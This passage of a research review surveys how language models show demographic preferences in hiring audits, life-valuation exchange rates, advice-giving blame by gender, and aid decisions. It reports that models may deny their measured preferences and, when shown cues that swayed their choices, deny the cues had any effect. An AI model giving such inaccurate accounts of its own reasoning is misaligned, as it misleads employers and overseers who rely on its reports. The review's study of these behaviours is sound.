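These prompts described the person asking for advice, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hiring. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) also studied users asking for help, testing six signals on seven models. The signals had broadly similar effects, but switching between them could still change the conclusion about bias.

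### Wording and the job advertisement

Small changes in wording can alter individual answers without changing the overall result much. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, wording each question five ways. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of cases. Some of this was randomness, since answers changed in 6.3% of cases when the same request was sent three times, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. The ranking of the models from most to least biased stayed mostly stable across the wordings, but 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places across four types of task.

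Changing the criterion for a decision has a larger effect. In Lukk's basic instructions, the criterion for allocating money was "funding priority". In a subset of disguised tests, the typical model gave people whose need had an outside cause $165 more than it gave people who had made a poor choice. This gap rose to $280 when the criterion was who would benefit most, and to $381 when it was who was most deserving.

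The rest of the prompt can also affect a model's racial preference. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote two versions of each of 20 job advertisements. One version promised equal opportunity and welcomed underrepresented candidates, while the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". They prompted six small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to act as a recruiter and score how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate of a stated race. They also prompted the models to act as a job seeker of that race and score their interest in the job.

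| Role and advertisement | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| Recruiter, exclusionary | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |
| Job seeker, inclusive | 8.11 | 8.48 | 8.52 | 8.43 |
| Job seeker, exclusionary | 7.42 | 6.88 | 7.27 | 7.35 |

With inclusive advertisements, models acting as recruiters scored minority candidates 1.10 to 1.29 points above white ones on a ten-point scale. Exclusionary wording reduced this average advantage to between 0.09 and 0.53 points, but one model, Mistral, scored minority candidates 1.27 points below white ones. In the job-seeker role, the same wording reversed the average preference for all three minority groups, though only slightly for Asian job seekers.

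Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the preference under inclusive advertisements "prosocial overcorrection". But the recruiter was recommending a job to a candidate rather than making a hiring choice, and a model might reasonably predict that a Black candidate would be more interested in an employer that promises fair treatment. The profiles also contained no qualifications, only the candidate's race and a line saying that the person was looking for work. The gap would probably be smaller with a full résumé.

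### Order and random variation

The order in which applicants are listed can matter as much as their race. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places. Measured in standard deviations, this is about twice their biggest demographic effect, although the data are too noisy to be sure that it is larger. An auditor can prevent order from creating a false group preference by placing each group in every position equally often.

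An uneven mix of applications can also make a model appear to favour one group when it doesn't. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than before. They traced this to their sampling, which had by chance put more of the weaker résumés under Black names. Comparing the groups on the same résumés reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

Another false positive comes from comparing several groups at once. Suppose an auditor calculates an average score for each of six groups and, to judge whether the gap between the highest and lowest is large, compares it with the gap between two runs of an identical prompt. Six random numbers tend to span a wider range than two. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six numbers and 1.13 for two, so the first gap will be about 2.25 times the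 second even if the model has no bias. Morla and colleagues found this mistake in an earlier draft of their own paper, where they had interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

After the correction, white male names still scored lowest in some of the hiring tests, but only slightly. The differences were 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same prompt.

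### What an audit needs to support a claim of inverted preference

An auditor who claims that a model favours disadvantaged groups needs to report which group it favoured and by how much, for comparisons chosen in advance. The overall spread between groups or the average absolute gap cannot support the claim.

The audit also has to be large enough to detect a small gap. In Gao and colleagues' audit, changing the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in about 7% of pairs. At that rate, an auditor needs about 5,500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one percentage point, and about 22,000 for a gap of half a point. These numbers assume independent pairs. Thousands of pairs built from a dozen résumés provide much less information, because they reuse the same few candidates.

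Two controls make the result easier to trust. The first guards against false alarms by drawing all the names from the same group, which shows how large a gap the method produces when there is no group difference to find. In the second, the auditor adds a known bias to the answers and checks that the analysis recovers it. If it doesn't, a finding of no preference may only mean that the analysis can't detect one.

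The preference should also persist when details unrelated to the applicants' merits change. An auditor can test this without making more requests by spreading them over many prompts. When Gan and colleagues simulated audits with 200 answers per model, those that used a single prompt missed the benchmark-wide bias score by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 1.9 points for those that sampled prompts at random. For hiring, the prompts should include single applicants, disguised comparisons, real advertisements in different styles, and the exact task an employer would give the model.

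Finally, the auditor should signal group membership in more than one way, check that the model recognises each signal, and report the results separately. If a model favours applicants labelled "Black" but not those with typically Black names, the result is evidence of how it responds to the label, but does not establish how it would treat Black applicants who never state their race.

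## How models weigh lives and assign blame by group

In most hiring audits, a model's preference for one group is a few percentage points. Researchers who ask models whose lives to save have reported far larger preferences, such as trading ten American lives for one Japanese life. The size of these ratios depends heavily on the method and the wording, but which groups the models favour has been somewhat more consistent. When people ask models for advice about their own bad behaviour, the models blame men more than women for the same acts.

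### From forced choices to an exchange rate

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that a model's choices imply are worth one life in another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculate it in four steps in *Utility Engineering*.

The researchers describe two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from Nigeria and saving a different number from the United States, and ask the model which it would prefer. The model must answer "A" or "B". They ask each question with the options in both orders. A program then picks further pairs of outcomes whose ranking is still uncertain.

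Next, they fit a random-utility model to the answers. It treats the utility of each outcome (how good the outcome is by the model's lights) as a number that varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μx and μy and variances σx² and σy², then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give a probability of 50%, and a larger difference moves the probability towards 0 or 100%.

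In the third step, they fit a curve to the average utilities for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of people saved, b is the utility of saving one person, and the slope a measures how much utility rises with N. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 person to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The researchers drop any group whose utilities fit the curve badly.

Finally, they look for numbers of people from two groups that have the same utility. If both groups have the same slope, then

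a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂

N₂ / N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

Suppose the slope is 0.1, and the utility of saving one person from the first group is 0.3 higher than that of saving one from the second. The exchange rate is then e³, or about 20 lives in the second group for one in the first. With a slope of 1, the same difference in utility would give a rate of only 1.35. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people saved therefore produces extreme exchange rates, even if its preference between the groups is modest.

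To see how modest the preference can be, suppose that every outcome's utility also has a variance of 0.25. The model with a slope of 0.1 would then save one person from the first group over one from the second 66% of the time, and ten people over one from the same group only 63% of the time. It seems misleading to say that this model values one life as highly as twenty others, since it only weakly prefers saving ten lives to saving one.

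If the slopes differ, the exchange rate also depends on how many lives are at stake. If the second group's slope rises to 0.12 in the same example, one life in the first group is worth about 12 in the second, but 1,000 lives in the first group are worth only about 3,900 in the second.

### GPT-4o's choices by nationality and religion

Mazeika and colleagues used this method to test how OpenAI's GPT-4o weighs the lives of people of 11 nationalities. Its choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Nigerians ranked highest, followed by Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans, roughly in order from poorer countries to richer ones. In a similar test of religion, about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. The researchers note that the model may deny these preferences if asked directly.

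These choices were largely consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. The researchers also translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, and inserted them into long programming logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these versions.

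However, a high correlation does not show that the exchange rates stayed the same. The outcomes in the paper's main set range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking Earth. Two sets of utilities can be almost perfectly correlated across such different outcomes and still differ in the small gaps between nationalities, which the exchange-rate formula magnifies.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities predict some answers outside the A-or-B format. But the experiments tested only finished assistants, so they cannot show whether post-training caused the ranking of nationalities. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data makes the utilities of different large models similar.

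### Race, sex and immigration status in newer models

The pseudonymous blogger arctotherium used the released code in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (October 2025) to test newer models on race, sex and immigration status. Most of the questions were about saving people from terminal illness. Nearly all the models valued white lives least, often by a very large ratio.

| Model | Implied value of one white life |
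|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | About the same as other groups |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1/8 of a Black life, 1/18 of a South Asian life |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 1/12 of a Black life, 1/17 of a South Asian life |
| GPT-5 | About 1/20 of a life in any other group |
| GPT-5 Mini | About 1/25 of a Middle Eastern life |
| GPT-5 Nano | Almost 1/100 of a South Asian life |
| Kimi K2 | About 1/800 of a South Asian life |

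Gemini 2.5 Flash and two DeepSeek models gave results similar to GPT-5's, ranking white people far below all other racial groups, which were roughly equal.

The sex ratios were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a woman at about 1.5 men, GPT-5 Mini at 4.35 and GPT-5 Nano at 12. Grok 4 Fast's weights were again close to equal. The blogger believes its developer, xAI, made it this way deliberately, but offers no direct evidence.

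The immigration results varied more. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued an undocumented immigrant at more than 40 native-born Americans, while DeepSeek V3.1 valued a native-born American at more than four skilled immigrants. Wording also had a large effect. Of all the categories, Haiku ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest and "illegal aliens" second lowest, above only officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. GPT-5's figures imply that it valued one undocumented immigrant at about eleven illegal aliens. The two terms describe largely the same people, so the models must have been responding partly to the tone of the label.

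Several of the newer models valued lives almost equally across nationalities. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued Nigerians, its highest-ranked nationality, only 33% above the French, its lowest. Two DeepSeek models were similarly even, and one of them put Americans slightly ahead. GPT-5 treated all 11 nationalities almost equally when the question was about people dying instead of being saved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's pattern.

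### How the measure changes the ratio

The released code can also measure the value of a life through deaths or through quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people far below everyone else when the measure was terminal illness, and about half as much when it was life years. When the measure was deaths, it valued Middle Eastern people below white people, though arctotherium warns that many answers in the deaths test were invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked white people last in the deaths test.

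A few utilities that arctotherium published for GPT-5 Nano show how a nearly even preference can produce a very large exchange rate. In the test about deaths, the average utility was −0.026 for the death of one American, −0.049 for one Pakistani and −0.062 for one Indian, with variances between 0.24 and 0.57. Under the random-utility formula, the model would choose the American's death over the Pakistani's about 51% of the time, and would treat one Indian death as very slightly worse than one Pakistani death. Yet in the exchange rates from the same test, one Pakistani life equals almost 50 American lives or 20 Indian lives. These ratios must come from the fitted curves and from questions about larger numbers of deaths, because the utilities for single deaths show no clear preference.

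GPT-5 Nano, a small model, is an extreme case. Its preferences are less coherent than the other models', and its utilities rose with the number of Chinese deaths. A larger model's ratio may reflect a much clearer preference, but readers cannot tell without seeing the utilities used to calculate it.

The blogger paid for the tests personally, which limited their scope. The models answered without reasoning first, because reasoning would have cost about 100 times as much. GPT-5's nationality result covers only deaths and its race result covers only terminal illness, so these results cannot show that GPT-5 is fairer about nationality than about race. The blogger gave few models more than one version of any test.

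### What the question leaves unclear

Soon after *Utility Engineering* appeared, a pseudonymous critic reran parts of it and argued that the models may not interpret the question as the researchers intended. In the original wording, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness, and the other that 500 Muslims are. The question does not specify what happens to the Muslims if the model picks the first option. A model could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the better one, without treating its choice as a decision about who dies.

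The critic illustrated this with malaria. News that a Nigerian has survived malaria is good, because the disease is common in Nigeria. The same news about an American is more worrying, because it may mean malaria has begun to spread in the United States. Someone could prefer the Nigerian news and still value both lives equally.

To test the idea, the critic reworded the options to state who would die as well as who would be saved. In the first option, 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and in the second, 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. With this wording, GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to equality.

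| Life | Compared with | Value in original wording | Value with cost explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | One Japanese life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American | One Japanese life | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | One atheist life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian | One atheist life | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the original wording, one Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives, below the paper's figure of ten. When the wording made the trade-off explicit, a Japanese life was worth 1.7 American lives, and the value of a Nigerian life fell from nearly 12 American lives to 2. The groups ranked in the same order in both tests, so a preference remained, but most of its apparent size disappeared with the new wording.

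The news explanation fits nationality better than religion, because learning that a Christian is ill seems to reveal no more about the world than learning that an atheist is ill. Yet the religious ratios shrank just as much. Spelling out the deaths may instead have made GPT-4o's answers depend more on the number of people. That steeper slope would shrink every ratio even if the preference between groups stayed the same. The published ratios cannot separate these explanations, because each ratio combines the slope and the group difference.

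The paper's first author replied that the researchers had meant the model to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and agreed that they should have been clearer about whether the outcomes were mutually exclusive. The author rejected the malaria comparison because people die of terminal illness everywhere. Some versions of the question specified people "who would otherwise die", which the author said had barely changed the utilities. The critic answered that the released code seemed to have produced the nationality chart without that phrase.

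The author also reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when the models were allowed to reason before answering. The author compared this to fast and slow thinking in people, and suggested that a model may have one set of values when it answers immediately and another when it deliberates. This matters in practice because both GPT-4o's original ratios and arctotherium's later ones describe immediate answers, while many current assistants reason before answering a difficult question.

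The two also disagreed about what the results imply for real decisions. The critic pointed out that a real emergency would provide far more context than a one-line question, and that a small change in wording had already shifted the ratios severalfold. The author thought a hypothetical choice was still a reasonable first test of whether a model's utilities guide its answers.

### Letting the model choose neither

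In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether GPT-4o ranks nationalities only because it has to choose. They asked the model to rate its preference between each pair of the same 11 countries, using a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle and a four-point scale with no neutral option. They asked about every pair in both orders and repeated the test three times.

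When given a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. Without that option, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers largely result from the question format and are poor evidence of a bias deep within the model. They did not calculate exchange rates, so their results cannot show how much a neutral option would change the ten-to-one figure.

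Mazeika and colleagues had already tried to allow for indifference. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of the outcomes, so a model that always answers "A" counts as evenly split. This also made the utilities fit the data better. Pure indifference should therefore have given exchange rates near 1, but GPT-4o still favoured some nationalities after this correction.

Both findings can be true of the same model. GPT-4o may have a weak preference that affects its answer only when it cannot call the options equal. Or it may have learned to answer "no preference" when a question is obviously about the worth of nationalities, much as the models in Lukk's aid experiment split money equally when only the names differed. The neutral answer is the better guide to how a chatbot would behave, because a chatbot can usually decline to rank people, but it is a weaker guide to a program that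 must choose where to send one ambulance.

### Forced choices under pressure

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning. The models chose which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. The choices were between men and women, young and old people, poor and rich people, left- and right-handed people, and Americans and Nigerians.

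The researchers then added a short cue favouring one group and, in a separate test, the same cue favouring the other. A cue might be a supposed survey result, the user's preference, or a claim that a thoughtful assistant would favour that group. Another kind gave three earlier examples in which the model had apparently saved the smaller group. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points, whereas repeating the test without a cue changed it by 1.1 points.

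A model that looks neutral may be easier to push in one direction than the other. In 44% of cases where a model showed no detectable preference at first, opposite cues had significantly unequal effects. Grok, for example, followed a survey about wealth only when it favoured the poor.

Cues had the reverse of their intended effect in about 18% of the statistically significant results, and in 75% of those for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Blandfort and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote before answering and found that these reversals often came with objections to discrimination. A model would write that the pressure to favour one group was unfair, then favour the other group instead of choosing evenly. The pattern resembles the early Anthropic experiment in which a request to ignore race led a model to favour Black students.

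The models gave unreliable accounts of these effects. When asked about a sample of the reversals, they usually identified the cue correctly but denied that it had affected their choice. An employer or hospital could not rule out a group preference by asking the model whether it had one.

In the life-saving test, reasoning reduced the effect of the user's preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by about 65% on average. But it more than tripled the effect of the three examples, because models often treated them as evidence of a hidden rule that they should follow. Reasoning may therefore bring a model's exchange rates closer to 1 when a question has no added cues, while biased examples in the prompt can still sway it.

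The researchers also ran three small pilots with more realistic decisions, all on GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The table shows how often the model chose the less advantaged group.

| Decision | Group chosen | No cue | Cue for this group | Cue for the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire evacuation by bus | Public housing zone, over Country Club Heights | 86% | 67% | 52% |
| Faster visa processing | Islamic centre members, over a Christian parish | 11% | 2% | 89% |
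| Emergency treatment | Patients on foot from a bus terminal, over patients in private ambulances | 47% | 81% | 88% |

Without a cue, the model strongly favoured the poorer area in the evacuation and the Christian applicants for visas, but showed little preference in the emergency. The visa result is the opposite of GPT-4o's ranking of religions, in which Christian lives came last. The models and the tasks both differed, and either could explain this, but answers to a question about terminal illness may not predict decisions about visas.

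The evacuation result could reflect a strong preference for the poor, since the published prompt gives the public housing zone 10 residents and Country Club Heights 25. It could also reflect need. The decision was about where to send buses, and residents of public housing are less likely to own cars, so a model that considered who could leave without help might make the same choice. Each pilot used a single scenario, and cues for either group often pushed the model the same way, so the percentages are best read as examples of how unstable these choices can be.

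### Blame for the same misconduct

Many people ask chatbots for advice about quarrels. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called GAMA-Bench to check whether models judge men and women by the same standard in these conversations. The test contains 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly and asks for an opinion. In one scenario, the narrator has diverted the money for a couple's beehives to another project and expects the partner to trust the decision.

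Language models wrote the scenarios with placeholders instead of gendered words, and other models checked them for hints of gender. The researchers added gender only at the end, so each scenario has a version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman". About half of the ten conflict types, such as controlling a partner's money or reading private messages, involve couples. The others, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, involve public life.

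Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi 2.5, answered both versions. Gemini 3 Pro then judged all the answers. For each one, it counted punitive and sympathetic words, rated from 1 to 5 how serious the answer made the behaviour sound, and estimated how much of the answer was empathy or instruction. It also recorded whether the answer placed all the blame on the narrator.

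| Average over ten models | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blame, couples | 82.8% | 59.8% | 23.0 points |
| Full blame, public conflicts | 69.1% | 62.8% | 6.3 points |

All ten models blamed men more often in both settings. Among couples, the difference ranged from 7.5 percentage points for Kimi to 37.4 for ByteDance's Doubao. Kimi's gap looks small partly because it blamed almost everyone, including 95.7% of men and 88.2% of women. The odds of full blame were still about three times as high for men.

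The tone of the answers differed too. In conflicts between couples, the models used 3.3 more punitive words per answer for men and 1.3 more sympathetic words for women. They also presented the men's behaviour as more serious, by 0.40 points on the five-point scale. In public conflicts the gap in seriousness was only about 0.04 points, but men still received more instructions and blame. The models seem to have treated men's and women's public offences as equally serious but written about them differently.

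The softer answers may not favour women in general. Every scenario includes someone who suffers from the behaviour. When a model excuses a woman who reads her boyfriend's messages, the boyfriend gets less support than a girlfriend would in his place. Treating women as less responsible is also an old stereotype. The test doesn't compare the models' answers with people's, so the models, with or without training against bias, may have learned a double standard that people already apply.

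### Is the difference about the wrongdoer or the partner?

In the scenarios about couples, changing the narrator's gender also changes the partner's, because every couple is a boyfriend and girlfriend. The 23-point difference could therefore come from harshness towards men, protectiveness towards women who suffer from the behaviour, or both.

Differences in physical danger might also help explain the gaps. A man who pushes his girlfriend may be more likely to injure her than a woman who pushes her boyfriend is to injure him, so a more urgent answer to the man could be reasonable. The results by type of conflict give this explanation only limited support. Minor violence had the largest gaps in punitive language and seriousness, but the smallest gap in full blame, at 19 points. The largest gap in full blame was 26 points, for invasions of privacy, where physical strength matters much less.

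The public conflicts avoid most of the problem because they never state the other person's gender. The 6.3-point gap there is therefore cleaner evidence that the narrator's own gender matters. But subtracting 6.3 from 23 doesn't isolate the effect of the partner's gender, because the two sets describe different kinds of behaviour.

Even in public scenarios, the narrator's gender can change how a story reads. In one, the narrator complains that a colleague stood threateningly close, then offers to forget it if the colleague works the whole weekend shift. A model may find the fear more believable from a woman and so see the offer as less of a threat. Adding same-sex couples would provide all four combinations of narrator and partner, so researchers could change one person's gender at a time and directly separate the effect of each person's gender.

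### Can a model judge the answers?

The judge is one of the ten models tested, so it could share their double standard. An answer that mentions "your girlfriend" suggests the narrator is a man, and the judge might then read the same sentence as harsher than it would if the narrator seemed to be a woman.

As a check, Si and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of 120 comparisons. This shows that the results do not depend on one judge, but GPT-5.4 was also one of the tested models and could have the same bias.

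In the second check, three volunteers compared 200 pairs of answers without seeing the original questions, the judge's scores or the researchers' hypothesis. They agreed with each other fairly well. The volunteers and the judge could each prefer either answer or call it a tie, and the volunteers' majority view matched the judge's in 83% of pairs for punitive language and 78% for full blame. The judge was therefore detecting differences that human readers also notice, although the wording of some answers could have revealed the narrator's gender to the volunteers as well. This agreement is about which answer was harsher, so it offers less support for the exact size of the gaps.

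### Base and post-trained versions of Qwen

To test whether post-training affects the double standard, Si and colleagues compared a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with three post-trained versions of the same size. The table shows the percentage of answers that put all the blame on the narrator.

| Model | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public: man | Public: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.3 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 40.7 |
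| Qwen3-4B | 40.7 | 17.0 | 43.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 48.9 | 23.3 | 65.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 71.5 | 33.1 | 55.5 | 48.7 |

For couples, the gap was 7.5 points in the base model and between about 24 and 38 points in the post-trained versions. Some increase was likely, because the base model rarely gave anyone full blame. But the relative difference also grew. The odds of full blame were 1.8 times as high for men in the base model, 3.1 times as high in the Instruct version, and 5.1 times as high in the Thinking version, which reasons before it answers.

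In public conflicts, the gap did not consistently grow after post-training. It was 9.9 points in the base model, and 1.5, 12.9 and 6.7 points in the post-trained versions. If post-training had taught these models to be harder on men in general, the gap should have grown in both settings. The results would fit better if the models had learned something specific to relationships, such as taking controlling behaviour by boyfriends seriously, but this is a guess because the researchers did not examine the training data.

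The base model's answers are also hard to interpret. They averaged about ten punitive words in public conflicts but only one in conflicts between couples, where the base model used more punitive words about women than about men. A base model often continues a post instead of replying to it, so the judge may have been scoring text that wasn't advice.

Model size had a similarly uneven effect. Among the ordinary post-trained Qwen3 models, the full-blame gap for couples grew from 3.3 points in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 25.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. In public conflicts, the gap shrank from 11.4 points to slightly below zero, though the larger models still used more punitive language and gave more instructions to men. The finding that the double standard grows with size therefore holds for tone in both settings, but for full blame only among couples.

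## Whether models favour the worse off or only certain groups

GPT-4o ranked nationalities roughly from poorer countries to richer ones. That order could come from concern for people who are badly off, or from a learned preference for certain groups regardless of how well off their members are. Hiring audits raise the same question, since women and Black Americans earn less on average than men and white Americans. Researchers have to vary a person's welfare separately from their group to tell the two explanations apart, and few have done so.

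### The prioritarian formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by a sum of transformed lifetime well-being. In symbols, the value of an outcome is

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where each w is one person's welfare and g is a function that always rises, but ever more slowly. The square root is a simple example. One more unit of welfare for someone at 4 adds √5 − √4 = 0.236, while one more unit for someone at 9 adds √10 − √9 = 0.162. The worse-off person therefore has the stronger claim to the unit, but not an unlimited one. If the person at 9 stood to gain more than about 1.47 units, that would outweigh one unit for the person at 4.

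The formula has no term for race, sex or nationality. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) states this property as an axiom called Anonymity, under which an outcome is exactly as good as before if people swap welfare levels and nothing else changes. When two people are known to have the same welfare, their group labels make no difference to the formula's result.

A group label can still matter when individual welfare is unknown. Suppose people in one group are equally likely to be at welfare level 4 or 9, and everyone in another group is at 9. An extra unit for a random member of the first group is worth 0.199 on average, compared with 0.162 for a member of the second. Once the decision-maker learns that both candidates are at 9, the difference disappears. Most résumé audits match the candidates' qualifications and leave out their wealth, health and family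 circumstances. A preference for Black names in such an audit is therefore compatible with prioritarianism, but also with several other explanations.

### Four explanations and what they predict

A model that favours a Black applicant over an otherwise identical white one may be treating race as a sign of lower welfare and giving priority to the worse off. It may instead follow the compensatory view and favour the applicant because of past discrimination, regardless of their present welfare. Or post-training may have taught it to favour certain labels for reasons unrelated to welfare or history. Finally, the model may infer that the applicant is more able, since the same grades or work history can be more impressive when achieved against greater obstacles. An employer who only wanted the best worker might favour the applicant for the same reason.

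The table shows whom a model would favour if only one explanation were true.

| Explanation | Equal welfare, different groups | Same group, unequal welfare | Advantaged group's member is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority to the worse off | Neither | The worse-off person | The advantaged group's member |
| Compensation for past wrongs | The wronged group's member | Neither | The wronged group's member |
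| Response to labels | The member of the group that training favoured | Neither | The member of the group that training favoured |
| Inferred ability | The member of the group linked with more obstacles | The worse-off person, if the records are equal | Depends on which obstacles the model weighs more |

A model that favours groups to compensate for disadvantage will usually make the same choices as one that responds to the groups' labels. One way to tell these explanations apart is to change the label while keeping the people the same. In arctotherium's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" very differently, which neither history nor welfare can explain. Another way is to test groups that have a long history of mistreatment but seldom come up in American discussions of bias. Roy and colleagues' null result for caste fits the label explanation, provided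 the models recognised the castes associated with the surnames.

Researchers can separate inferred ability from priority by testing a decision in which ability is irrelevant, such as emergency aid, or by checking whether the preference grows as the candidate's record gets stronger. In the hiring experiment by Wang, Shen and Thaler, women and Black candidates gained more from the same skills than white men did, which is consistent with inferred ability. *Biases in the Blind Spot* gives a more direct hint from a test of university admissions, in which a model that admitted a female applicant wrote that her test score might not be a "fully accurate reflection" of her potential. But this is a single case, and a model's written reason is weak evidence of what caused its decision.

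### Equal circumstances, different groups

The claimants in Lukk's appeals for aid have nearly equal welfare, and their race had only a small effect on the ratings. This is roughly what we would expect if models favour the worse off. But Lukk did not vary social class, and a claimant's name can still suggest how much help they could get from relatives.

Loan applications provide evidence against the view that models favour people purely because they are worse off. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minority applicants by 6 percentage points when the stated finances were the same. It mentioned ethnicity as a reason in 1.7% of its loan decisions. In one example, a janitor with an income of $156,564 and a poor credit score wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. The model questioned the income in one version of the application and accepted it in the other, though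 only the applicant's ethnicity had changed. People with the same income may not be equally well off, but someone earning over $150,000 is not an obvious candidate for extra help.

### Rich and poor applicants with no group named

If models responded only to race and gender labels, they would treat rich and poor people alike when a profile mentioned neither race nor gender. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) tested this in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* with 30,000 invented applicants to 60 American colleges. They gave four small open models each applicant's grades, test scores, activities and signs of family income, and asked whether to admit the applicant.

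Among applicants with similar academic records, those who qualified for a fee waiver, which colleges offer to low-income families, had 1.86 to 5.87 times the odds of admission of those who did not. The models also favoured applicants whose parents had not been to college. At the most selective colleges, Gemma 2 admitted 27% of the academically strongest applicants from the most disadvantaged fifth, more than four times its rate for similarly strong applicants from the most privileged fifth.

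The models did not favour applicants for every sign of poverty. With other details held constant, applicants from richer postcodes had slightly better odds, as did those from private schools. The preference for poorer applicants seems to depend on a field in the profile that explicitly marks them as disadvantaged. "Fee waiver: yes" may therefore work much like a group label that admissions guidance has long associated with giving people a chance.

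When Nghiem and colleagues also asked the models for a short justification, first-generation status appeared in 66.8% of the explanations and postcode in 5.1%. The models sometimes cited hardship as a reason to admit someone with weak grades, which looks more like giving priority to disadvantaged applicants or compensating them than inferring that they are more able. But asking for reasons generally reduced the measured advantage of a fee waiver or first-generation status. The models also marked down some strong applicants for having faced no hardship, contrary to the usual guidelines for American admissions officers.

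Models can also treat poorer people worse. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) describes an audit in which models explained science and mathematics problems to Indian and American students with different backgrounds. Every model varied the complexity of its explanations with family income. On one set of problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations for high-income Indian students were 0.43 grade levels more advanced than those for low-income students. Race, caste and gender made no significant difference in most conditions. The researchers count the simpler explanations as a harm, though a student might find one easier to learn from.

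Similarly, *Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports that models steered students they took to be poor towards less prestigious universities. The reputation score of the universities Mistral's model recommended was 41% lower for "low-class" profiles than for "high-class" ones. The model may have been suggesting places the student could afford, but the researchers object that this ignores scholarships. In both studies the model was advising one person, not sharing out something scarce, so there was no claim of greater need to offset a stereotype about what poor students can manage.

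### Poor countries and rich countries

The clearest attempt to separate need from group membership compares academics from different countries. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Karim and Tan (2026) prompted five models to act as a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV with only one of two academics of the same rank, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. They paired each of 32 Northern countries with each of 80 Southern ones, in both orders.

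They then used national income per person to estimate what each model would do if both countries were equally rich.

| Model | Chose the Southern requester | Estimate at equal national income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models strongly favoured the South overall, but most or all of this preference disappeared at equal income, where GPT-4o leaned towards the North. A Southern country ten times richer than another had roughly a tenth of the odds of being chosen. Requesters from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda won nearly every comparison, while those from Qatar and Saudi Arabia usually lost. The models were also more likely to choose the Southern requester when the Northern rival came from a richer country.

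In 6.3% of the comparisons, such as Qatar against Portugal, the Southern country was richer. In these pairs, the three large models chose the requester from the South, the usually favoured group, only 38% to 44% of the time. A fixed preference for the South would have kept the figure well above 50%. Compensation for colonial rule also explains the ranking poorly, since Ethiopia came near the top although Italy occupied it for only about five years.

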